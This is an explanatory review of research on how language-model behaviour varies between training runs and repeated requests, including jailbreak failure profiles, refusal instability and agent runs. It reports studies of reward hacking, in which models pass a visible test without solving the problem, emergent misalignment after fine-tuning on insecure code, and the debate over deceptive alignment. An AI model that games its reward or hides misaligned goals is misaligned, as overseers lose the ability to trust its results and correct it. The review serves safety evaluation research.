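Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an already trained network on a new task, was usually far more stable. In one experiment, Kwok and colleagues took a larger ResNet trained on 100 image classes and fine-tuned it on ten others. Disturbances of 0.001% and 1% at the start of fine-tuning led to final weight distances of 39.4 and 40.4, but the barrier was zero both times, so the networks stayed in one basin.

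Language models followed this pattern less neatly. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT models from different stages of pre-training, the version with the most pre-training had the largest barriers on two of five tasks. They saw a similar trend on mathematics problems with OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They suspect that long pre-training makes models brittle, but did not test this explanation.

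The size of the run effect therefore depends on how much of the recipe a developer repeats. Fine-tuning one pre-trained model several times will often produce more similar models than starting each time from new random weights, but the BERT and OLMo results are a reason to check whether it has in a given case.

### Language models that agree on average

Pre-training of language models also has sensitive periods. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), a disturbance of size $10^{-5}$ at step 2,000 changed 28 of a model's 200 answers on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, while accuracy stayed at 56.0%. Each PIQA question has two options, so 14 answers must have gone from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. From step 4,000 onward, the same disturbance changed no answers. Differences grew mostly in short windows of training, but the loss fell smoothly and did not show where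 those windows were.

Two models can therefore show a behaviour at the same rate but in different cases. If two models from the same recipe each refuse 12% of requests, one model's log gives the right refusal rate for the other but may poorly predict which requests the other refuses.

Larger models trained from different seeds seem to agree more closely. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that such models assign to the next token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The models started out alike because all their predictions were nearly uniform. During training they became sharply more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest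 never did. Agreement was more reliable on frequent tokens and function words, such as "the", than on rare tokens and content words.

Average scores over many tests can be steady across runs even when results on single tests are not. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a three-billion-parameter model, each with a different random seed that changed the initial weights and data order. The runs' average scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. But when the researchers first trained the models on artificial sequences of brackets, the effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across the seeds. If they had used only one seed, they could have concluded either that the bracket training hurt grammar or that it helped.

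### From small differences to separate outcomes

For some abilities, training runs form separate groups rather than scattering smoothly around a typical model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many models that differed only in their seeds and plotted the whole distribution of scores.

| Task | Models | Seeds | Scores across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
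| Adding numbers longer than any in training | Small transformers, several sizes | 200 per size | Low and high clusters at many sizes |
| Counting over longer ranges than in training | Small transformers, several sizes | 250 per size | Low and high clusters near the size where the ability appears |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | Qwen2.5-0.5B with its last attention layer and output layer reset | 80 per data mixture | Mostly near 0% with 5% MMLU examples in training, two clusters with 10%, all near or above the guessing rate of 25% with more than 20% |
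| Turning English statements into questions | Transformers with 3 or 6 layers | 80 per setting | One cluster near 70% with 3 layers, clusters at 0% and 100% with 6 |

The MMLU experiment only approximates repeated training, because all 80 models kept most of the same pre-trained weights. It shows clusters in a real language model, but their sizes might differ if each model had been trained from scratch.

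Researchers have long argued about abilities that appear suddenly as models get larger. In the addition task, the share of successful runs rose gradually with size, while the most common score jumped. Someone who trained one model at each size could therefore see either gradual or sudden improvement, depending on the random seeds.

Pass-or-fail marking can make a gradual difference look like a jump, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers, which varies continuously, and still found the clusters. But the distribution of ordinary training loss across 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, so a developer who watched only that loss could not tell which cluster a model would fall into.

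*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a mechanism for some of these splits. Attention is the part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use when predicting the next one, and each of a model's many attention heads makes its own selection. For instance, to complete a repeated string, a model must use tokens from the matching place in the first copy.

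The researchers studied Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to complete the string, but some smaller models never did. The ability appeared at different training steps for different seeds, and earlier on average in larger models. In each successful run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped within a short stretch of training.

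To find the cause, they took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, even though the rest of the earlier checkpoint was unchanged. The earlier checkpoint already had most of what the task required, but its attention was on the wrong positions.

A simpler task helps explain the suddenness. The researchers trained a small transformer to compute each output bit as the parity of 3 out of 16 input bits (whether the number of ones among those three is odd). Two of the three bits give no information about the parity, so finding only part of the pattern does not lower the loss. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped when attention heads began attending to the right inputs for one output bit. Models with different seeds learned the bits in different orders and at different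 times. When the researchers pushed attention towards the right inputs, learning became smooth and almost immediate.

If training ends at a fixed step, runs that learn an ability at different times can end up differing in whether they have it at all. A slow run might catch up with more training. That is less likely for the models that turn statements into questions, because their training examples fit two rules equally well and so don't favour switching from one to the other. The evidence on attention comes from models with fewer than a billion parameters doing elementary tasks, so it is unclear how much of the variation in complex behaviour it explains.

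### A mean that describes no model

In the question task, a model chooses which verb to move to the front of a sentence. It can follow the sentence's grammatical structure, which is correct in English, or use a cruder rule based on word order. Zhao and colleagues tested the models on sentences where the two rules give different answers, so a model scores 100% if it always follows structure and 0% if it always follows word order.

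With one training mixture, the mean score across 80 seeds was 68.8%, but the models' scores clustered near 0% and 100%. If every score were exactly 0% or 100%, 55 models would have succeeded and 25 would have failed, giving a standard deviation of 46 points. One standard deviation either side of the mean would then span 22% to 115%, which excludes all 25 failures and extends above the maximum possible score.

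The mean still gives the chance that a new run will learn the right rule, but it predicts that run's score badly, missing by at least 31 points every time. Training a few more models might not expose the problem, because they could all belong to one group, as with the flattery logs. With three seeds, this would happen about 36% of the time.

The same thing could happen with the refusal rates in the earlier example, which had a mean of 12% and an assumed standard deviation of 3 points between runs. Four in five runs might produce models that refuse 10.5% of requests, and the rest might produce models that refuse 18%. The mean and standard deviation would be the same, but no model would refuse 12% of requests.

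### The debate about path dependence

Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, were debating these differences before most of this evidence existed. Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2022) asked in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* whether training tends to produce models that behave well only so that they can pursue other goals later. During training, such a model would look the same as one that shares its developers' goals, so the answer depends on which of the two training is more likely to produce.

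Hubinger described two possibilities. With high path dependence, the order in which a model learns things affects where it ends up, so different runs can reach very different models. With low path dependence, similar runs all reach essentially the same simple solution. (The path here is the course of training, not a conversation's history.)

As evidence for high path dependence, he cited BERT models that generalized differently after fine-tuning on the same data, and reinforcement learning setups in which some runs succeed and others learn almost nothing. As evidence for low path dependence, he cited grokking, in which a network performs poorly on new arithmetic problems for a long time and then settles on an exact method. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but considered both views plausible and allowed for cases in between.

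Hebbar and Hubinger developed the distinction later that year in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. If path dependence is high, one model's log is weak evidence about other runs. Early structures survive, though, so a test halfway through that model's training is a good guide to the finished model. If path dependence is low, one finished model can represent the others, but halfway tests are unreliable because late training may replace what they measured.

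They also warned that consistency over time and consistency between runs might not be opposites, and the later experiments support this. Kwok and colleagues' networks diverged early and then became stable, as the high view predicts. All ten of the largest Pythia models learned to complete the string, which fits the low view. But only some of the smallest models learned it, and they did so abruptly, so a test shortly beforehand would have missed the ability. For these small models, neither an earlier checkpoint nor another run reliably predicts whether a given run will learn to complete the string.

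Strong evidence for low path dependence comes from Mingard and colleagues in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They compared two ways of finding a network that fits a training set $S$ perfectly. One is to train with SGD. The other is to draw random weights repeatedly and keep only the networks that happen to fit. If $P(f)$ is the chance that random weights produce the function $f$, then for any $f$ that fits, the second method finds it with probability

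$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g \text{ fits } S} P(g)}.$$

The Bayesian posterior involves no training path. Across several standard networks and datasets, a function's posterior probability correlated closely with the probability that SGD finds it. Sampling from the posterior and training with SGD both favoured a tiny fraction of the possible functions, mostly simple ones. The researchers concluded that SGD is not the main reason networks prefer such functions, though they also found smaller effects that depended on the optimizer.

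This result is about the probabilities of different functions, and two runs can still learn different ones. Suppose that 69% of the random networks that fit the question-formation data follow grammatical structure and the rest follow word order. If SGD produced the same proportions, it would match the posterior perfectly, but one run would still be a poor guide to the next. For agreement between SGD and the posterior to make runs similar, nearly all of the posterior's probability must also fall on functions that behave alike in deployment.

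One commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* doubted that a single answer about path dependence would hold for all training processes, and later evidence supports that view. Runs from the same recipe agree most where the training data largely determine the solution, as with frequent words, and can differ where several solutions fit equally well. One model's log is therefore better evidence of how other models from its recipe behave in situations where the training data determined the behaviour than in situations the data left ambiguous.

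## How much safety behaviour differs between training runs

In a test of 150 small models, Chang and colleagues found that the training recipe substantially influenced how often a model failed, but that the prompts it failed on depended mostly on the particular run. Training two models on the same examples of requests to refuse therefore does not ensure that they fail on nearly the same prompts.

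### The refusal study

Developers usually build a language model by pre-training a base model on a large body of text, then post-training it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Chang and colleagues asked whether a second pre-training run on the same text, followed by the same safety training, would give a model that fails on the same jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model answer a request it should refuse).

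The researchers started from DataDecide, a public collection of models that includes repeated pre-training runs. It has 25 recipes that differ only in their pre-training text, each with three base models of about a billion parameters trained from different seeds. They post-trained each of these 75 base models twice, changing only the order of the examples. The resulting 150 models each answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, giving about 9.6 million responses. An automated judge marked each response as a refusal or a failure to refuse.

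Each model therefore has a failure rate for each prompt, and the researchers correlated these rates between every pair of models. The correlation doesn't measure differences in overall failure rate, so if one model failed 5 percentage points more often than another on every prompt, their rates would still correlate at 1.

Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. At a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 11 points. This noise would keep even two identical models from correlating at 1, so Chang and colleagues applied a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

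$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}.$$

Here $r$ is the observed correlation, and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the two profiles. A profile's reliability is the correlation it would have with a second profile measured from 20 new responses by the same model. The researchers estimated it by correlating each model's odd-numbered responses with its even-numbered ones. If the two halves correlate at $h$, the reliability of the full profile is $2h/(1+h)$. For example, if $h$ is 0.90 for both models, each profile's reliability is 0.947, and an observed correlation of 0.78 between the models is corrected to 0.82.

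| What two models share | Corrected correlation | Chance that a prompt failing at least 90% of the time on one model does so on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same recipe, but different pre-training runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the recipe nor the run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

When two models are built on the same base model, one model's profile predicts 97% of the variation in the other's, as measured by the squared correlation. That share is 66% for two runs of one recipe and 61% for models from different recipes. A new pre-training run lowered the correlation by 0.173 on average, and by at least 0.145 in each of the 25 recipes. Changing the pre-training text as well lowered it by only another 0.032.

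Some of the agreement between separate runs exists because certain prompts are easy or hard for every model. The researchers could remove this shared part for 1,212 prompts that each combined one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 attack templates. For each model, they estimated how well each template worked in general and how readily the model answered each request, then subtracted both to leave the effect of the particular combination. On these prompts, the subtraction increased the gap between the correlation for models with the same base and the correlation for models from different runs from 0.210 to 0.525. Models from the same pre-training run therefore share many weaknesses to particular combinations of request and template.

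Differences between training runs also affect attack rankings. The template that worked best on one model remained the best in 67% of pairs when the post-training seed changed, but in only 27% when the pre-training run changed. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points, their order reversed a quarter of the time on a model from a different run of the same recipe, compared with 2.2% of the time on a model built on the same base.

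The judge is the weakest part of the measurement. It often missed refusals and put the average failure rate at 52.8%, but an audit of its labels reduced this to 27.8%. Models with the same base give very similar responses, so the judge could have made the same mistakes on each of them and exaggerated their resemblance. To check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written them. Their labels still gave a gap of 0.156, with an interval from 0.036 to 0.294, compared with 0.203 from the judge on the same responses. So the gap exists, but its size is less certain than the three-decimal correlations suggest.

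It also appeared when the researchers replaced the safety data with examples from other public datasets. But all the models come from one family and had the same style of post-training.

### Repeating the seed does not recover the model

Models with the same base also share a pre-training seed, which might explain their resemblance. Chang and colleagues tested this by pre-training one base model two more times from its original seed, on their own hardware. They gave the new base models the same post-training as the original.

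Models from different runs with this seed correlated at 0.844 on average. Within this recipe, the average was 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models built on the same base, so reusing the seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between those two figures. The two reruns shared the same machines and software but still correlated at only 0.851, so the change of hardware does not fully explain the remaining difference.

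The researchers also trained one base model that shared only the original's initial weights and another that shared only its data order. Neither kind of sharing made a detectable difference. The correlation was 0.822 in both cases, against 0.823 for runs that shared neither.

All these reruns use a single base model, so the exact figures might differ for another. But the results agree with the hardware-rounding experiments in the previous section. A developer who lost a model's weights could not expect to reproduce its particular weaknesses by rerunning the same code with the same seed, unless the arithmetic was also identical.

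### How often a model fails

The recipe had more influence on a model's overall failure rate. Chang and colleagues averaged each model's rate over the jailbreak prompts and split the variance between models into three parts:

| Source | Share of the variance in overall failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Base model within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

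The training recipe can affect how often models fail but have little effect on which prompts they fail on most, because a correlation doesn't reflect the overall failure rate. If training on one body of text makes models slightly more compliant on every prompt, their failure rates rise, but the prompts where they are weakest still vary as much from model to model.

However, the intervals overlap, so the study does not firmly establish that the recipe influences the rate most. Even on the central estimates, the pre-training run and the post-training seed together account for about half the variance.

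Comparing recipes using a single model of each is therefore unreliable. The standard error of one model's rate, given earlier as 3.44 points, was about as large as the standard deviation between the recipes' means, 3.5 points. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons ranked the recipes in the opposite order from the full set of six models per recipe. A difference of a few points that someone attributes to the pre-training text could easily be a difference between two runs.

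### When later training varies more

In the refusal study, changing the post-training seed had little effect on which prompts a model failed on. Results have varied much more with other kinds of later training, sometimes when the runs started from the same weights.

One example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, expressed a willingness to harm people when answering questions unrelated to programming. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using two seeds for each open model.

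Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Both versions completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They counted a model as showing emergent misalignment if the insecure-code version scored significantly lower than the secure-code version. The table gives the size of the drop for each model that showed emergent misalignment with at least one seed.

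| Model | Parameters | Drop with seed 100 | Drop with seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Two models showed the effect with both seeds, three with only one, and the other seven with neither. A researcher who used only one seed could have reported either two affected models or five.

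The split between consistent and inconsistent models makes the seeds look more different than they were. Llama's drop of 0.99 did not count as misalignment, but Qwen3-235B's drop of 1.02 did. One significant result and one non-significant result do not show that two runs differ, because both could be noisy measurements of the same effect. Seed 200 gave the larger drop in all five models. If the direction were random for each model, one of the two seeds would give the larger drop in all five one time in 16. If the seed put the training examples in the same order for every model, the five comparisons are less independent than they look.

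The timing of the damage shows the differences between seeds more clearly. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested truthfulness during fine-tuning. With seed 100, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had learned the whole coding task by step 20 and was still about as truthful as the version trained on secure code. With seed 200, its truthfulness fell around step 3, when it had learned only 6% of the task. A developer who chose a safe stopping point from the first run would have stopped the second far too late.

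Reinforcement learning can produce larger differences. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that earn a reward. It may learn reward hacking, earning the reward without doing the intended task. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies ways to detect reward hacking, but one of its side experiments repeats the same training with ten seeds.

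They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on short programming problems. Each prompt showed the model one test and kept the other tests hidden, and the model earned its reward by passing the visible one. After 120 training steps, the ten runs had ended in three different conditions:

- Seven were reward hacking. They passed the visible test much more often than they passed all the tests, by a margin of over 30 percentage points. One of them passed the visible test on 98% of problems and all the tests on fewer than 2%.
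- Two had collapsed, and passed even the visible test on fewer than 5% of problems.
- One could still solve problems and had a gap of no more than 30 points. The researchers label it honest, though this numerical rule does not prove that it never cheated.

If three of these ten runs are picked at random, there is a 29% chance that all three reward hack, which could give the impression that the training always leads to reward hacking. Ten runs is also a small sample, compatible with a long-run share of reward-hacking runs anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

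Some differences of this kind are temporary. In a related experiment with the larger Qwen3-8B, Jiang and colleagues penalized the model whenever their detector found signs of a shortcut. After 120 steps, the share of 60 test problems that the model passed honestly ranged from 0% to 40% across ten runs. The standard deviation between runs was about 14 points, whereas sampling error alone would produce about 5.5. The run at 0% had stopped submitting any code, but it recovered to 17% by step 240. Another run submitted almost no code at step 120 and never recovered.

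Averages can even change sign between seeds. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained Qwen3-8B to write out its reasoning and then decide whether to speak or stay silent at a given moment in a group conversation. To test whether its decisions depended on the content of the reasoning, they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler in one test and cut it off halfway in another. If the content matters, half the reasoning should preserve more of the original decisions than filler does.

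Before reinforcement learning, filler changed 40.3% of decisions and half the reasoning changed 27.7%, a difference of 12.6 points in the expected direction. After training with a reward for correct decisions, the difference was 4.6 points with one seed, −7.0 with another and 11.0 with a third. Each result, including the negative one, was statistically significant when the researchers tested it across individual decisions.

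These tests treat the training run as fixed, so they can't show what the reward does in general. Mendi and Bent also tried a reward that gave a higher score when the decision depended on the reasoning, and got 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points. The average is 5.6 points higher than with the simpler reward, but that difference is about equal to its standard error across runs. The experiment measures reliance on written reasoning, not refusal or harm, but an analyst who compared refusal rates from one run of each reward would also be unable to separate the reward's effect from variation between runs.

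Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning can also alter overall safety. According to Chang and colleagues, Fraser and colleagues (2025) found that a model's harmfulness varies with the random seed used for fine-tuning, even when the data are benign.

### Why the results differ

Changing the seed introduces different amounts of randomness in these studies. In the refusal study, a new post-training seed only changed the order of a fixed set of examples, so both models eventually learned from the same responses. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from attempts it generates itself, so a run that happens to find a shortcut early can be rewarded for it and use it more often, while another run may not find it for some time.

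Mendi and Bent used group relative policy optimization, which may strengthen this effect. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt counts according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If every attempt gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. This happened in about 15 of every 16 groups in their original set-up, so the few others had a large influence on the run. A model that fails every attempt also gets little help in recovering. This could explain why some runs collapse, although the seed experiments did not test it.

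How much training runs differ also depends on how directly the training data teach the behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code made models significantly misaligned in 28% of Schreiber and Goldstein's combinations of model and seed. When they used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned. The advice was itself harmful, so the models did not have to generalize far to score badly on questions about harm. Insecure code taught the behaviour less directly, and the seed had more influence on the result.

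In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal and colleagues (2025) extended the Pythia family to fifty pre-training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found highly consistent training across seeds apart from a few outliers. This is compatible with the refusal study because average performance can be stable across runs while the models disagree on individual prompts. Chang and colleagues also point out that none of the models in *PolyPythias* had learned to refuse.

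Zhong and colleagues (2021) studied BERT models with several pre-training seeds and several fine-tuning seeds for each. Chang and colleagues report that in such collections a new pre-training seed adds less disagreement between predictions than a new fine-tuning seed, the reverse of what they found for jailbreaks. One possible reason is that developers usually fine-tune BERT with a new output layer that starts from random weights, so a new fine-tuning seed changes those weights as well as the order of the examples.

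The base model's influence also depends on how much later training changes the model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared models question by question before and after narrow fine-tuning. On large sets of questions, the fine-tuned models' safety scores correlated only weakly with the pre-trained model's, at about 0.3 on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the refusal study's 0.984, because Zhang and colleagues compared a raw pre-trained model with a fine-tuned one, whereas the refusal study compared two finished assistants with the same post-training.

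Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced a much safer model at the same training loss, so broad misalignment was more closely related to how much the model had learned than to the schedule used. Seeds may therefore matter most when training stops near the point where misalignment begins, because small differences in progress can then change whether the model is judged misaligned.

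### The cost of repeating large runs

None of these studies shows how much the largest deployed models would differ between whole training runs. Schreiber and Goldstein tested a model with 671 billion parameters, but they repeated only its fine-tuning. The refusal study repeated pre-training too, but its largest models had a billion parameters.

Within that range, the gap in correlation between models with the same base and models from different runs did not change dramatically with size. For one recipe, it was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. The smaller gap at a billion fits the finding by Fehlauer and colleagues that larger models trained from different seeds agree more closely on the next token. But with only three pre-training runs at each size, it is weak evidence of a trend and can't safely be extrapolated to models hundreds of times larger.

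The computing time needed for each run rises steeply with model size. Chang and colleagues cite Madaan and colleagues (2025), who pre-trained ten seven-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. Each run took about 15,000 processor-hours on Nvidia A100 graphics processors. At that rate, repeating the refusal study's 75 pre-training runs with models of this size would take about 1.1 million A100-hours, not counting post-training or testing.

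A developer with that much computing power would usually rather train one larger model. Repeating only the post-training would take much less of it and would measure part of the variation. However, the refusal study suggests that this would miss most of the differences in which prompts fail, because those came mainly from pre-training.

### What one model's log says about its successor

A log of jailbreak attempts against a deployed model is most informative about its successor if both use the same base model and their post-training differs only in the order of the examples. Nearly the same prompts would then work against both models, though some that almost always worked against one would work less than 90% of the time against the other.

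Models with the same base would still differ a little in their overall rates. The post-training seed accounts for 19 of the 51 percentage points of variance within a recipe. If the same proportion applies to the square of the 3.44-point standard error, these models' rates have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Two such models would typically differ by about 3 points ($2.1 \times \sqrt{2}$), compared with about 4.9 points for two pre-training runs of the same recipe. These figures are rough because the researchers corrected the rates for judge errors before splitting the variance but not before calculating the 3.44 points.

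A real successor on the same base will usually have new post-training data as well, so 0.984 is closer to a best case than a forecast. The evidence on how much similarity survives is mixed. Chang and colleagues cite Itzhak and colleagues (2025), who found that models' cognitive biases depend more on the base model than on the instruction data. They also cite Lu and colleagues (2026), who compared branches of one pre-training run that differed only in the last 1% of the text. After identical post-training, the branches differed in their refusal behaviour. Reinforcement learning could also lead the successor to reward hack even if the logged model never did, or the reverse.

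If the developer has pre-trained a new base model, the old log is still a reasonable guide to its overall failure rate, provided the recipe is similar, but a much poorer guide to its particular weaknesses. Even with the same recipe and safety training, about 39% of the prompts that almost always succeeded against the old model would no longer do so. The new model would also have weaknesses of its own that the log does not contain, so this drop does not show that it is safer. If the developer tested only the old failures, the new model would look better partly because those prompts were chosen for succeeding against a different model. Replaying ordinary logged conversations would avoid that selection. Chang and colleagues suggest that each new pre-training run may need its own search for jailbreaks.

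People outside the company often don't know whether a successor has a new base model, but its failures may help them tell. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of their 75 pre-training runs and looked for the closest match among the models from the other post-training seed. They found the correct run all 75 times. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they still found it 98% of the time. The method was much less accurate at identifying the recipe of a previously unseen base model, with 24 correct answers out of 50.

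A close match between the failures of two deployed models would therefore be good evidence that they share a base model. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the researchers showed that the method works when post-training differs only in its seed, and a company could alter the pattern by changing its safety data without pre-training a new model.

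## How much one model varies when the same request is repeated

Each answer in a log is one of several that the same model might have given. A logged refusal shows that the model can refuse that request, but not whether it would refuse every time or one time in ten.

### Sampling temperature

A language model gives every possible next token a score $z_i$, and the software running the model converts these scores into probabilities:

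$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The operator chooses the temperature $T$. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model starts its answer with "Sorry" 90% of the time and with "Sure" 10% of the time, a ratio of 9. At temperature $T$, the ratio becomes $9^{1/T}$. At 0.5 the ratio is 81, so "Sorry" has a 98.8% chance, and at 0.3 it has a 99.9% chance. A temperature of 0 conventionally means greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most likely token.

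Repeating the same request often produces different answers even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draws.

### Why answers vary at temperature 0

The rounding errors that make training runs differ can also slightly shift a finished model's token probabilities. If two tokens are nearly tied, this shift can reverse their ranking, and from that token on the model continues a different text. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a case in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* where "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

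In September 2025, Horace He argued on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, that responses to a repeated request vary mainly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Many engineers had blamed processor cores that finish their share of a sum in an unpredictable order, but by his account a model's calculations rarely include the kind of addition whose order depends on which core finishes first. Willison (2025), who had believed the older explanation, quotes his main argument.

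Batch size affects how the software divides its matrix multiplications, and so the order in which it adds numbers, as Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. One user's answer can therefore change because other people are using the service at the same moment.

Different hardware has a similar effect. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points with the usual 16-bit arithmetic and zero with 32-bit arithmetic. AIME has 30 questions, so 9.15 points is fewer than three questions. On a 500-question mathematics test, the 16-bit standard deviation was 1.04 points. This model writes out long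 reasoning before it answers, which gives small differences more time to grow. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't, had a standard deviation of 1.71 points on AIME.

Operators can prevent much of this variation by forcing a fixed order of addition, but this slows their servers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its serving software, compared with 61.5% in the Thinking Machines post. The software also accepts a seed for each request, which makes answers repeatable even above temperature 0. However, a repeatable answer may not be typical. If a model refuses a request in 30% of random draws, repeating the request with one fixed seed will produce either a refusal every time or no refusals at all.

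Sometimes the prompts differ slightly even when the request is the same. For example, the standard template for Meta's Llama 3.2 puts the current date into the system prompt. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests over two calendar days, the change of date alone made answers to as many as 37.6% of prompts differ between processors.

### Refusals that flip

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's response to a harmful request changes between refusal, partial help and compliance when the request is repeated. Each of four open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled the answers. The table shows the share of requests whose answers received more than one label.

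| Model | 5 answers at temperature 0 | 5 answers at temperature 1 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

These shares depend on how many answers the researcher collects. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time and refuses otherwise, a set of five answers will include both outcomes 41% of the time, and a set of 20 will do so 88% of the time. The last column is therefore higher partly because it covers more answers.

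Some flips also come from the judge. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same text all five times at temperature 0, yet for nine of them the judge gave the identical answers different labels. Many flips are between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests that flipped across the 20 answers fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers have the same label. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were.

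Larsen concludes that testing each request once is unreliable. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label of five answers 90.3% of the time at temperature 1 and 98.7% at temperature 0. These figures are slightly high because the single answer is one of the five.

Because a model's answers to the same request can vary, one answer isn't enough to classify an individual request. But one random answer per request still gives an unbiased estimate of the overall compliance rate, although a noisier one than several answers would. If a model complies with a certain harmful request 10% of the time, one logged answer in ten will differ from the majority, and those answers belong in the compliance rate. An analyst who replaced each set of answers with its majority label would record a rate of zero for that request.

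### Agent runs

An agent makes many choices in a row, so repeated runs can differ in more than wording. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems with automated tests. They ran each of the 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on every problem, for 60,000 runs in total. Stronger models are now available, so the table is useful for its standard deviations rather than its success rates.

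| Model | Scaffold | Success rate at the recommended temperature (SD) | Success rate at temperature 0 (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
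| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

Each combination's best and worst runs over the 500 problems differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Temperature 0 did not reduce the variation, and three of the six standard deviations at temperature 0 exceeded 1.5 points. It may not have increased the variation either, because with only ten runs, a measured standard deviation of 1.5 is compatible with a true value from about 1.0 to 2.7.

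Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other. A developer who tests at temperature 0 to avoid noise but deploys at temperature 1 may therefore measure different behaviour from what users will see.

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs token by token to find where they first differed. The median pair diverged within the first 1% of the run. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the first difference typically came at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0.

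In one example at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B on a problem from Django, a web framework, were identical for 93 tokens. The first run then wrote "Let me search" and the second wrote "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

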